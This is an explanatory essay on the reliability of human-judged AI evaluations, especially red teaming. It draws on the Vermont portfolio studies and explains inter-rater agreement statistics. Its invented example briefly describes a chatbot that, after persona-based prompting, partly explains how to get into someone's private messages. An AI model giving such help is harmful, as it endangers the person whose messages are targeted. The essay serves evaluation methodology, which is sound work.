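# The reliability of open-ended, human-judged AI evaluations, with evidence from the authentic assessment movement

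## Evaluations in which people judge open-ended work

In an open-ended, human-judged AI evaluation, someone puts an AI system through a conversation or scenario with no single correct response, and someone then judges what the system did. A prominent kind is red teaming, the deliberate probing of an AI system for harmful or unwanted behaviour.

In an invented example, a company wants to know, before it releases a chatbot, whether the chatbot will help a user get into someone else's private messages. A tester asks it outright for help, and it refuses. She tries again as a worried parent, then as a novelist researching a plot, and after twenty-odd messages the chatbot gives her part of a method. A rater then scores the transcript using a written guide, on which 0 means a refusal and 3 means help that a beginner could follow. He gives it a 2, and the company counts any score of 2 or more as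 a failure. After testing 80 such goals, the company reports that the chatbot failed on 12 of them, an attack success rate of 15%.

The 15% figure depends partly on the model and partly on the tester and the rater. If the tester had given up after ten messages, or if the rater had thought the partial method too vague to be useful, the count would have been 11. Readers can't tell from the percentage how many of the other 79 verdicts were that close.

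### Who relies on such evaluations

Red teaming comes from military war-gaming, where a red team thought like the enemy to find weak points in a plan. Cybersecurity practitioners adopted the method, and AI developers took it from them. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the red teaming of language models as an emerging standard practice in industry, government and academia. OpenAI and Anthropic have made it a key part of their model evaluations, and the European Union has included it in its AI Act.

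People want different things from red-teaming results depending on their job. The harms a red team looks for affect which guardrails a developer builds, while policy staff tend to care about regulatory compliance and the company's reputation. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who design or evaluate the collections of prompts that red teams use, and found that practitioners' disciplines influenced how they understood the work. Some treated it as exploration and others as classification. Two teams with these different outlooks could examine the same model and write quite different reports.

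In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) write that static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items, already inform decisions in several areas, including model releases, marketing, procurement and public policy. They object that a benchmark score is a poor guide to how a system behaves once the public has it. They think red teaming, one of the alternatives, also falls "woefully short" of allowing systematic assessment.

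Generative models are hard to evaluate partly because developers build them for a wide range of uses that nobody has listed in advance, so it is unclear exactly what an evaluation should measure. The same input can also produce different outputs on different runs. Using human judges solves neither problem, and judgments may also vary from one judge to the next.

### The complaint against multiple-choice tests

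American schools faced much the same measurement problem around 1990, when several states began to replace or supplement multiple-choice tests with essays, portfolios and hands-on tasks.

Standardized testing had grown fast in the years before. *Testing in American Schools* (1992), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, reports that 29 states had mandatory testing programmes in 1980 and 46 did in 1990. Revenue from commercial tests more than doubled in real terms between 1960 and 1989, while enrolment grew by only 15%. Schools had once relied on oral and written examinations. Multiple choice displaced them because there were so many children to test and officials wanted comparable results. It was a proxy, used in the hope that pupils who could pick out the right answer could also do the work.

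Grant Wiggins, a researcher and consultant on school reform, compared relying on multiple-choice tests to judging someone's driving from a written test alone. In *The Case for Authentic Assessment*, Wiggins (1990) argued that multiple-choice items show whether students can recognise or plug in what they have learned, but not whether they can plan a piece of work, revise it and justify the result. He also thought that the format did damage whatever its content, because pupils came to believe that learning was cramming. Dale Carlson, who directed California's testing programme, said in *New Tests Based On Performance Raise Questions* (Rothman, 1990) that multiple-choice tests covered 30% of the curriculum and that the state had to do something about the other 70%.

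The scores also had problems. In 1987 John Cannell, a paediatrician in West Virginia, read that pupils in his largely disadvantaged state had scored above the national average. He asked the other states how their pupils had done, and almost all said theirs had also scored above it. Researchers at CRESST, a testing research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, essentially reproduced the finding with more rigorous methods. One of them, Lorrie Shepard, attributed much of it to teaching to the test.

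The old tests could reasonably be defended as cheap, consistent and able to show trends across a whole country. Pupils improved between 1979 and 1985 on one widely used series, the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills, even on items meant to measure higher-order skills. Wiggins himself allowed that conventional testing was probably adequate if the aim was only to monitor performance, but he objected to using it to improve performance.

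AI researchers are dissatisfied with static benchmarks for a similar reason. In both cases the fixed test is convenient, but critics question whether success on it is good evidence of ability in the activity it stands in for.

### The call for tasks worth doing

Doug Archbald and Fred Newmann of the University of Wisconsin set out an alternative in *Beyond Standardized Testing* (1988), written for the National Association of Secondary School Principals. Rothman's *Schools Urged To Develop Wider Set of Assessments* (1988) reported that they wanted tasks that were "worthwhile, significant, and meaningful--in short, authentic." Their three criteria for such tasks were disciplined inquiry, which draws on prior knowledge and in-depth understanding; the integration of knowledge, which means grasping how things relate; and "value beyond evaluation," which means that the pupil should produce knowledge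 and not merely reproduce it.

Wiggins seems to have coined the phrase "authentic assessment". In *What is “authentic assessment”?*, he recalled doing so while working with the Coalition of Essential Schools, and credited Newmann with the first use of "authentic" in a book. In his widely read 1989 article, "A True Test", Wiggins defined authentic tests as representative challenges within a discipline that are somewhat ambiguous and ill-structured, with more depth than breadth.

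Wiggins thought tasks could be theoretical as well as practical, and his favourite example was from pure mathematics. Pupils know that the squares on the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle add up in area to the square on the longest side. They experiment to find out whether the same is true of other figures, such as rhombuses, and then try to state a more general theorem. This is what mathematicians do. Since there is no list of options to choose from, someone has to read the pupil's reasoning and decide how good it is.

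Researchers have never agreed on a definition of "authentic" assessment. *Defining Authentic Classroom Assessment* (Frey, Schmitt and Allen, 2012) reviewed 109 publications that defined the term and found nine separate ingredients in the definitions. Realism, which most people take to be the defining feature, appeared in 60% of the definitions for school-age children and 48% of those for college and professional training. It is safer to distinguish performance assessment from authenticity. A performance assessment is a test in which people carry out a complex task and raters judge the work. It is authentic when the task resembles real work, and in many performance assessments it does not.

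### The state programmes and the doubts about them

States took up performance assessment quickly. In 1990 a survey by Pamela Aschbacher of the University of California, Los Angeles, found seven states with performance tests in at least one subject besides writing, six more developing them and another ten exploring the idea. In 1991, 36 states had writing assessments and 21 had other kinds of performance assessment, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. *Can Performance Assessment Survive Success?* (Brewer, 1994) reports that by 1994 the New Standards Project alone was working with 17 states and six school districts on portfolios, projects and similar tests.

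The tests varied a good deal. California ran a voluntary science assessment in 1989–90 with about 600 schools, in which pupils rotated through five stations, moving roughly every fifteen minutes. At one station they worked out which materials conduct electricity. At another they devised a system for classifying leaves, then explained how they would adjust it to fit a new "mystery leaf". Other states collected work that pupils had done over a longer period. The portfolio chapter in the Hoover Institution's *Testing Student Learning, Evaluating Teaching Effectiveness* contrasts Vermont, where pupils put five to seven of their "best pieces" into a mathematics portfolio, with Kentucky, where the state prescribed the types of writing a portfolio had to contain.

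Measurement specialists were uneasy about the new tests from the start, and several told Rothman so in 1990. H.D. Hoover, who directed the Iowa testing programme, thought the tests were less reliable and less valid than the old ones, and said they only looked more valid. Robert Linn of the University of Colorado warned that it was risky to judge a pupil's science in general from one or two tasks. Some parents were suspicious too. Shirley Weber, vice president of the San Diego school board, said of portfolios, "It begins subjective, and it ends subjective."

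Wiggins answered the charge of subjectivity by arguing that certain procedures make human judgment credible: training for the judges, sample papers that show what each level of work looks like, readers who do not know whose paper they have, and audits. He pointed to New York's Regents examinations, which had included essays since they began, and the Advanced Placement programme, which had long used open-ended questions. Both had kept the public's trust. Human scoring cost about $2 a pupil, against one cent for multiple choice, though a state could save money by testing only a sample of pupils.

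This disagreement was factual, but in 1990 there was little evidence to settle it. Hoover complained that he had seen nobody gather any. Carlson thought states should go ahead so that researchers would have something to analyse, and that in the meantime a narrowed curriculum did more harm than any statistical defect. George Madaus of Boston College worried that the movement might turn out to be a fad, but he agreed at least that the problems could not be solved without data from working programmes. The states did go ahead, and researchers could then measure how reliable the scores were.

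### The vocabulary of measurement

Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, describe a performance assessment as a task that a student performs on a particular occasion and a trained rater evaluates. In one of their tasks, Electric Mysteries, fifth- and sixth-graders had to use batteries, bulbs and wires to work out which of five possibilities was inside each of six closed boxes.

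The task is the exercise, and an occasion is one time it is given. The rater is the person who judges the work, though in AI evaluations the rater may be another model. For Electric Mysteries, raters looked at the circuit a child had built to test a box as well as the answer, since a child can guess right. Raters use a rubric, which is a set of written criteria for each score. Some of the mathematics tasks in the same research had a six-point rubric, where 1 meant off track, 4 acceptable and 6 outstanding.

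Shavelson and colleagues treat the resulting score as a sample, because the child could have been given different boxes, on a different day, with a different rater. A teacher wants to know how well the child can investigate circuits in general, so the score on these six boxes is useful only to the extent that it would have been much the same with others.

Reliability is how far scores would stay the same with other, equally acceptable raters, tasks or occasions. The Office of Technology Assessment explained it to Congress through questions that also apply to the chatbot. Would the score be about the same tomorrow? Do these particular questions represent the wider range of skills? If people do the scoring, do they agree? Raters can agree with each other even if the score would change tomorrow or the questions don't represent the wider range of skills, so agreement between raters is only part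 of reliability, though people often report it as reliability.

Validity is how well the evidence supports the way people interpret and use a score. A test therefore cannot be valid on its own, as Frey and colleagues point out. Suppose every rater in a state rewards long essays. Their scores might be extremely consistent, even from one set of raters to another. A principal would still be wrong to use those scores to decide which pupils can construct an argument, although they would serve well enough for a study of essay length.

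### Matching the parts

A red-team exercise has almost the same parts as a school performance assessment, with the model in the student's place.

| Part | School performance assessment | Red-team exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is under test | A student | A model |
| Task | An essay question, an experiment, a set of mystery boxes | A prompt, a scenario or an attack goal |
| Occasion | One sitting | One run |
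| Person who gives the task | A teacher or test administrator | The tester |
| Record of the performance | An essay, a lab notebook, a portfolio | A transcript |
| Rater | A trained teacher or other judge | A person, or another model, who judges the transcript |
| Rubric | A scoring guide for quality | Criteria for what counts as harmful or unwanted |
| Result | A score for a pupil, a school or a state | A finding about the model, often an attack success rate |

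The match is close enough that the old doubts mostly still apply. Linn's worry about one or two science tasks applies even to the 80 goals in the invented chatbot test, because somebody chose them and a different 80 might have been harder or easier for the model. Weber's worry about subjectivity applies to the rater who gave the transcript a 2. Each goal is also tested on only one occasion, in a single conversation, and the system can answer differently the next time.

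The main difference is that a red-team tester invents the task while giving it. Every child who did Electric Mysteries faced the same kind of boxes with the same equipment, whereas one tester made up the worried parent and the novelist after a refusal. Some red teams instead use a fixed collection of prompts, such as AdvBench, a 2023 set of 500 adversarial strings. That brings their testing closer to the school assessments but loses the free probing that made red teaming attractive.

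For both kinds of test, therefore, a reader of a mathematics score or a 15% failure rate still needs to find out whether another competent team, working independently, would reach the same judgment.

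## What agreement between raters measures

A company that wants to know whether another team would reach the same verdict on a chatbot can start with the easiest part to test, which is whether two raters agree. It has both raters score the same transcripts independently, then compares their scores. Several statistics measure this agreement, and the same pair of raters can show excellent agreement on one and poor agreement on another.

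### The same score and the same ranking

Percent agreement is the share of transcripts to which both raters gave the same score. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't account for how far apart the raters were when they differed. On the 0-to-3 harm scale from the chatbot test, scores of 0 and 3 count as one mismatch, the same as scores of 2 and 3. Percent agreement also doesn't account for how often the raters would have matched by chance.

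Correlation measures whether the transcripts one rater scores high also get high scores from the other. It runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 one rater's scores don't help predict the other's. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman correlation uses only their order. Neither changes if one rater scores every transcript higher by the same amount.

Suppose two raters, Ruth and Carl, score five transcripts. Ruth gives them 1, 2, 3, 1 and 2, and Carl gives them 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1. Their correlation is 1, but their percent agreement is zero. The company counts a score of 2 or more as a failure, so Ruth would report a failure rate of 60% and Carl a rate of 20%.

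Ruth and Carl rank the transcripts in the same order but give them different scores, so they are consistent but don't agree. Consistency is enough for a developer who only wants to know which of two models behaved worse, as long as the same people rate both. A developer who publishes a failure rate needs agreement, and so does a regulator who sets a maximum failure rate.

Raters can also agree on nearly every score yet distinguish poorly between cases. This combination of high agreement and low reliability is easy to produce in red teaming, because most transcripts may contain no harm, although *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines*, a plan for rating the policies of scientific journals, describes it as rare.

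### Chance and rare harms

Ruth and Carl now read 1,000 transcripts and flag the harmful ones. Each of them flags 20, and they have 8 flags in common.

| | Carl flags it | Carl passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth flags it | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Ruth passes it | 12 | 968 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Two raters made the same decision on 976 of 1,000 transcripts, so their agreement is 97.6%. If each had instead flagged 20 transcripts at random, both would have flagged a given transcript with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, and both would have passed it with a probability of 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.04%. Their expected agreement would have been 96.08%.

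Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Ruth and Carl, kappa is (0.976 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.39. They agreed 1.52 percentage points more often than expected by chance, out of a possible 3.92. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

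If Carl had passed every transcript without reading any, he would have agreed with Ruth 98% of the time, more often than he did by reading them, but kappa would have been 0. If harm had been common, and each rater had flagged 500 transcripts with the same 24 disagreements, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.95.

Kappa doesn't show whether raters disagree more about passes or failures. The journal-policy researchers planned to calculate agreement separately for "yes" and "no" ratings. Doing the same here shows that when either rater passed a transcript, the other also passed it about 99% of the time, but when either flagged one, the other flagged it only 40% of the time. Both raters would report the same 2% failure rate to the company, but an engineer trying to fix the failures would get two lists that mostly differ.

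*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) notes that lopsided labels are common in AI safety work, so it reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which used social media commentary to track harms from AI, two annotators checked samples of the output. On some samples one annotator gave the same answer every time, and kappa was 0.000 even though the two mostly agreed.

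Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, traces it to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti. The 2026 study also encountered the extreme case, in which both annotators gave every issue a 5 on one measure, so statistics that depend on variation in the scores could not be calculated.

One response is to estimate chance agreement differently. Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected statistic, puts chance agreement on a yes-or-no question at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of cases that the raters flag. For Ruth and Carl, this gives 3.92%, compared with 96.08% under kappa's method. AC1 is therefore about 0.975, while kappa is 0.39 for the same thousand decisions.

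*Move Fast and Mend Things* takes its high AC1 and raw agreement as signs of strong reliability. That seems too generous when the rare cases are the ones that matter. Ruth and Carl's AC1 is high mostly because they both passed 968 transcripts, but the company hired them to find the harmful ones. A low kappa doesn't show that the raters were careless, either. Each flagged only 20 transcripts, which is not much evidence of how well they recognise harm, and the sensible remedy is to have them rate more transcripts that might contain it.

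The choice of formula sometimes matters less. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians judged whether chatbots' replies to people in suicidal crisis met a list of criteria. The share of replies that met a criterion ran from about 5% for safety disclaimers to about 90% for avoiding moralising, so the paper reports both kappa and AC1. Averaged over pairs of clinicians, kappa was 0.640 and AC1 was 0.690.

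### Vermont's "Outcomes" scores

Vermont's portfolio programme produced a real case much like the invented one. In *The Reliability of Scores From the 1992 Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program*, Koretz, McCaffrey and colleagues (1993) examined how closely pairs of raters' scores matched in the first statewide year. Raters scored mathematics portfolios from 1 to 4 on seven criteria. In grade 8, two raters gave the same score for "Outcomes of Activities" to 89% of pupils, but the reliability coefficient for that criterion was only .35.

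This "reliability coefficient" was a Spearman correlation between the two raters' scores, so it measured only the part of reliability that depends on the raters. It was low because nearly all the scores were the same. The first rater gave a 1 to 233 of the 253 pupils (92%). Koretz and colleagues calculated that raters assigning scores at random in those proportions would have agreed 85% of the time. The two raters actually agreed 89% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.26.

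Only the scores of the remaining 20 pupils could show whether the raters recognised better work. The other rater gave the same score to fewer than half of these pupils.

The level of agreement on "Outcomes" could come from careful scoring of work that deserved a 1, or from chance, and these scores can't distinguish the two. Koretz and colleagues did not conclude that the raters were guessing, but they did not assume the scoring was careful either, because reliability was low on the programme's other criteria too. A red team whose raters agree on 97% of transcripts has the same problem if nearly all of those transcripts are refusals, and it would need to check how the raters did on harder material.

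### Several raters and graded scores

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and its basic form treats all disagreements as equally bad. A weighted version counts near misses as partial agreement. Fleiss's kappa can be used with more than two raters. It calculates the share of rater pairs that agree on each transcript, so if two of three raters flag a transcript, one pair in three agrees. It then averages these shares and corrects for chance using the proportion of all ratings that fall in each category. Because it pools everyone's ratings without tracking who gave which score, it can't identify an unusually harsh rater.

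Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement where kappa uses agreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Researchers using Krippendorff's alpha can choose a measure of disagreement that suits their scale. For numerical scores it is usually the squared difference, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Truong and Koyejo (2025) note in *AI Measurement Science* that alpha also handles missing ratings and any number of raters, which is useful when each rater can score only some of the responses. Alpha does not show why raters disagree, because a consistent gap between raters and random scatter both lower it.

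The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the pieces of work. The agreement form counts a steady gap between raters as error, while the consistency form leaves it out. For Ruth and Carl's first five transcripts, the consistency ICC is 1, the agreement ICC is 0.58, and alpha is 0.44. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms of the ICC and ask researchers to state which one they used. An "ICC of 0.8" alone could describe raters who give nearly the same scores or raters who stay about two points apart.

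Raters can also do well on every one of these statistics and still be wrong, like the essay raters who all rewarded length.

### Four raters who scored at different levels

In Vermont, agreement between raters was high but correlation was low. *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. In that study, 148 teams of three students designed products that combined two everyday objects, such as a refrigerator and a calendar. Most teams had help from a language model. Four raters, each with at least five years' experience in innovation management or industrial design, scored every proposal for creativity without knowing which team had written it.

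The raters agreed a fair amount about which teams did better. Correlations between pairs of raters, based on each rater's average score for each team, ranged from .35 to .55. A reader who saw only Krippendorff's alpha, which was about .03, might conclude that the scores were close to worthless.

Huang and colleagues attribute the near-zero alpha to severity, a rater's consistent tendency to score lower than others or, in red teaming, to flag more harm. The harshest rater's scores averaged 3.05 and the most lenient rater's 5.36, on a composite built mainly from seven-point scales. Yet these two raters' scores correlated at .53, almost the highest of any pair. They agreed more than most pairs about which proposals were better, even though they disagreed the most about how good the proposals were.

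Differences in rater severity had little effect on the comparison between teams in this experiment, because every rater scored every team and a harsh rater lowered all the teams' averages by about the same amount. If Huang and colleagues had given each team to a different rater, a team's score would have depended heavily on which rater it got. The same can happen when a red team divides its transcripts among raters.

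The raters differed in more than severity. Correlations of .35 to .55 mean they could still disagree considerably about which teams were best. Averaging all four raters' scores raised the agreement ICC for individual proposals from .17 for a single rater to .44, which is still modest.

### "Within one point"

Testing programmes can make agreement look better by counting two scores as a match if they are no more than one point apart. Koretz and colleagues refused to do this in Vermont, because even random ratings often fall within one point of each other on a four-point scale.

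Two raters using a four-point scale can produce 16 combinations of scores. The scores are identical in four of these and one point apart in another six, so raters who pick scores at random, with all four equally likely, will come within one point of each other 62.5% of the time. On a ten-point scale the figure would be 28%. Chance agreement is higher when most scores are alike. If Vermont's "Outcomes" scores were paired at random, about 98% of pairs would be within one point.

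Many Vermont writing teachers were apparently told in training that one point off was "close enough". On the chatbot's harm scale, one point can separate a pass (1) from a failure (2).

### Labels for kappa

Researchers often label kappa values with words such as "substantial". The most familiar labels come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They wrote that the divisions were "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis.

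The neurologists agreed on only 43% of the Winnipeg patients when sorting them into four categories. Their kappa for those patients is about 0.21, which counts as "fair". Ruth and Carl agreed on 97.6% of their transcripts, and their kappa of 0.39 also counts as "fair". The label doesn't show how often the raters agreed, how many categories they used, or how common each category was.

Other researchers set different thresholds. *Reliability of subjective evaluation in assessing elite table tennis players' performance* classes any kappa below 0.40 as low, so by its standard Ruth and Carl's agreement would be "low" rather than "fair". *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a teaching page from the University of York, gives the better advice that what counts as good agreement depends on what people will use the ratings for. A kappa of 0.39 might be tolerable for picking out transcripts that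 deserve a second reading, but it would be a poor basis for telling the public exactly which requests a chatbot mishandles.

### The transcript stays the same

Agreement statistics measure how closely raters' judgments of the same existing work match. Ruth and Carl read the same transcripts, from the same tester pursuing the same goals, and each transcript records a single run of the model. Even if they had agreed on all 1,000, the company would not know whether another tester or set of goals would have produced the same number of failures.

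Hiring more raters can't fill that gap. Truong and Koyejo argue that when benchmark scores are unstable because of the choice of test items, adding annotators will not stabilize them. If the tester in the original chatbot example had stopped at ten messages, the transcript would have contained only refusals, and any number of raters could have agreed, correctly, that the transcript was harmless.

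## Rater error and how far training reduces it

Two raters may disagree about a transcript because one was tired or because the case was hard. Raters also make errors that follow a pattern, and an evaluator who knows the pattern can check for it, train raters to avoid it, or sometimes correct the scores afterwards.

### Severity, central tendency, halo and drift

Ruth gave each of five transcripts a harm score one point higher than Carl did, so she was the more severe rater. If she reads all of one model's transcripts and Carl reads all of another's, the first model will look worse even if the models behave identically. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) warn in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that people can easily mistake this effect for a real difference between systems.

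Central tendency is the habit of staying in the middle of the scale. On the chatbot's 0-to-3 harm scale, a cautious rater might give flat refusals a 1 and complete instructions a 2. The company counts scores of 2 or more as failures, so its failure rate wouldn't change, but its engineers could no longer tell a partial method from one a beginner could follow.

A halo effect occurs when a rater's impression of one feature influences their scores for other features. For example, if raters score harmful detail and tone separately, a rater who likes the chatbot's polite, worried manner may score the detail as less harmful than it is. The impression can also carry over from one transcript to the next.

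Drift is a change in a rater's standards over time. A rater who gives a partial stalking method a 2 on Monday may, after reading several hundred transcripts about stalking, find a similar one unremarkable and give it a 1. A model tested later in the week would then appear safer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, notes that severity can drift and needs monitoring. One way to monitor it is to slip already-scored transcripts into later batches.

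### Vermont's portfolios

The best-documented case of rater error in the performance assessment movement is Vermont's portfolio programme. The state had no regular statewide testing before 1988, when it began planning a system. Officials wanted to encourage good teaching and local variety, but also to compare schools by a common standard. Committees of teachers designed most of the programme. After a pilot in 138 schools, it went statewide in 1991–92, covering mathematics and writing in grades 4 and 8.

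In mathematics, raters scored each of a pupil's "best pieces" separately on seven criteria, four for problem solving and three for communication. In writing, raters gave one set of scores to a single best piece and another to the rest of the portfolio, on five criteria: purpose, organisation, details, voice and usage. Every criterion had a four-point scale. Vermont also gave a standardized Uniform Test, in which all pupils wrote in response to the same prompt.

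Koretz and colleagues, who evaluated the programme for the research organisation RAND, found that the correlation between two raters' scores in the first year averaged only .33 in mathematics and between .34 and .43 in writing. On the Uniform Test of writing, the correlation was .75 in grade 4 and .67 in grade 8.

Classroom teachers don't seem to have favoured their own pupils when scoring their writing portfolios. Volunteers rescored a sample of the portfolios, and in the grade 4 results for best pieces, both groups' scores averaged 2.8.

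Koretz and colleagues could only suggest causes, one of which was the rubrics. The general definitions of the four writing levels described how often something occurred, while the definitions for particular criteria often described its quality or extent. Mathematics raters had to keep 28 score levels in mind. Training was another possible cause. Vermont wanted scoring to also serve as professional development, so it trained as many teachers as possible instead of giving a smaller group more practice.

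The portfolios also varied widely. In one sample of three schools, 57 grade 8 mathematics portfolios contained about 80 different tasks, only two of which appeared in more than one school. Raters on a standardized test can practise on sample answers to the question they will score, but Vermont's raters had to learn general criteria and adapt them to whatever tasks each portfolio contained.

### The second year

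Vermont changed the scoring for 1993 by bringing the raters to a single site for five days in June. Twice a day, they scored pieces that already had agreed scores, then discussed where they had differed. Viadero (1995), in *Even as Popularity Soars, Portfolios Encounter Roadblocks*, reports that more than 160 teachers spent those five days on fewer than 7,000 portfolios.

*The Reliability of Vermont Portfolio Scores in the 1992-93 School Year* (Koretz, Klein and colleagues, 1993) reported correlations between raters of .72 in grade 4 and .79 in grade 8 for mathematics, and .56 and .63 for writing. The mathematics figures are more than double the previous year's .33, but the two years' headline figures are for different kinds of score. The 1992 figures are averages for single criteria, while the 1993 figures are for a total score that combines all the criteria and pieces. Totals are usually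 more reliable because some of the errors cancel out.

The table compares like with like. It uses total scores throughout, and adds two later years from Stecher, in *Portfolio Assessment and Education Reform*.

| Correlation between two raters' total scores | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, grade 4 | .60 | .72 | .76 | .80 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | .53 | .79 | .83 | .89 |
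| Writing, grade 4 | .49 | .56 | .74 | .64 |
| Writing, grade 8 | .60 | .63 | .69 | .66 |

Reliability in mathematics improved a good deal and kept improving. The correlations for single-criterion scores also rose, from an average of .42 to .57 in grade 4 and from .38 to .65 in grade 8, when calculated the same way in both years. Reliability in writing hardly changed in 1993 and was still below .70 two years later. The Uniform Test's correlations would also have been higher if calculated from total scores, at .87 and .82, so the writing portfolios were much less reliable than the test.

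### What the training changed

In *The Evolution of a Portfolio Program* (1994), Koretz, Stecher and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in single-criterion scores came from some raters being harsher than others, and how much came from raters disagreeing about which pupils did better.

| Share of variation in scores | 1992, grades 4 and 8 | 1993, grades 4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: some raters harsher than others | 9% and 7% | 2% and 2% |
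| Mathematics: raters rank pupils differently | 6% and 8% | 5% and 4% |
| Writing: some raters harsher than others | 13% and 8% | 9% and 5% |
| Writing: raters rank pupils differently | 18% and 18% | 13% and 16% |

In mathematics, differences in how severely raters scored almost disappeared. Calibration sessions should have roughly this effect, since a rater who keeps scoring a point below the agreed score can see it and adjust. In writing, the bigger problem was that raters ranked the pupils differently, and most of that disagreement remained. If one teacher values a poem's voice and another its control, telling either to be more lenient won't make their rankings agree.

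Vermont changed several things at once, so the improvement can't show the effect of training by itself. Koretz and colleagues say only that it may have come from tighter control over training and scoring. The writing results are another reason not to credit training alone. Koretz told Viadero (1993), in *RAND Urges Overhaul in Vt.'s Pioneering Writing Test*, that the same strategy had failed in writing, which suggested more basic problems in the design. For example, one required piece could be a poem, a short story or a personal narrative, and raters applied the same criteria to all three. RAND recommended simpler rubrics written for particular genres.

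In a small rescoring exercise, mathematics raters scored portfolios on the fifth day that they had already scored on the third. In grade 8, their two total scores correlated at .92, compared with .79 between different raters. The gap was wider in grade 4 writing, at .83 and .56. Raters seem to have had stable personal interpretations of the criteria. If tiredness or carelessness had caused most of the remaining disagreement, they would have disagreed with themselves about as much as with each other. They may have remembered some of their earlier scores, although a few said informally that they recognised the portfolios but did not remember the scores.

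Koretz and colleagues also found signs of a halo effect. In grade 4 mathematics in 1992, a pupil's scores on two different criteria correlated at .35 when the same rater gave both, but at only .20 when different raters did. In 1993 the figures were .50 and .39, a smaller gap. Raters scored a whole portfolio before starting the next, so their impression of one piece could easily influence their scores for the others. A rater's personal preference, such as for neat work, would have had the same effect on the correlations.

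Giving each piece in a portfolio to a different rater would break this link. The researchers estimated that it would raise the reliability of a typical grade 4 criterion score from .45 to .54, about as much as having a second person score the whole portfolio. It would also make scoring much harder to organise. A red team that gives one rater all the transcripts from one model faces the same trade-off between reliability and ease of organisation.

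### What Vermont could report

Vermont had planned to publish the share of pupils at each score level and to compare districts and schools. After the first year, RAND advised it to publish only statewide averages. The averages were fairly precise despite the poor scoring, because individual errors largely cancel out over thousands of pupils. In grade 4 mathematics, the margins of error were around 0.05 points on the four-point scale.

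Errors don't cancel out in the same way for the share of pupils at each level, because unreliable scoring spreads scores out and puts too many pupils near the extremes. In grade 4, 17% of pupils received a 2 for understanding the mathematical task, but Koretz and colleagues estimated that the true figure was about 8%. They thought even their corrected estimates were too risky to publish.

Red-team results have the same problem, since an attack success rate is the share of cases above a cut-off. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts are harmful, and a rater misjudges 5% of transcripts at random. The rater will miss about one harmful transcript but wrongly flag about 49 harmless ones, and will report an attack success rate of 6.8% when the true rate is 2%. Reading more transcripts would narrow the margin of error around 6.8% but would not move the estimate closer to 2%.

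By 1993, mathematics raters agreed well enough for Vermont to consider reporting average total scores for supervisory unions, which are groups of school districts. These averages provided little information, more because of the units and the small samples than because of the raters. In grade 4, 48 of 58 unions were within 0.1 points of the state average. RAND still advised reporting writing scores only for the state as a whole, but Viadero reports that Vermont released results for supervisory unions in both subjects.

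### Tests on which raters agreed

Vermont's low rater agreement was unusual for a performance assessment. Trained raters added almost no error to scores on the hands-on science tests that Shavelson, Gao and Baxter analysed, or on hands-on tests of military jobs. Koretz and colleagues say that Vermont's raters agreed much less than raters in studies of other tests that ask people to produce their own answers.

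The most likely explanation is that the raters in those studies had less to interpret. The boxes in Electric Mysteries were standard, so the scoring guide could specify in advance which circuits would reveal what was inside, and raters could practise on other children's attempts at the same task. In Vermont, pupils and teachers chose the problems, so the state could not write a rubric for each one in advance.

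Genre-specific rubrics are a compromise between general criteria and a separate guide for every task. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal testing programme, tried them on writing portfolios in 1992. According to Stecher, correlations between raters ranged from .59 to .68, which was higher than Vermont's correlations on single writing criteria but well below those on the Uniform Test.

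Raters agreed more closely in Pittsburgh than in Vermont, though Pittsburgh gave pupils almost as much freedom in choosing their work. Pupils in grades 6 to 12 picked an important piece, a satisfying one, an unsatisfying one and a free choice, and the district deliberately left these terms vague. Raters gave each portfolio three scores on a six-point scale, for accomplishment, use of writing processes, and development as a writer. Correlations between raters on the individual scores were .60 to .67 in middle school and .71 to .77 in high school. In Vermont's second year, the correlations for individual writing criteria averaged .46 in grade 4 and .52 in grade 8.

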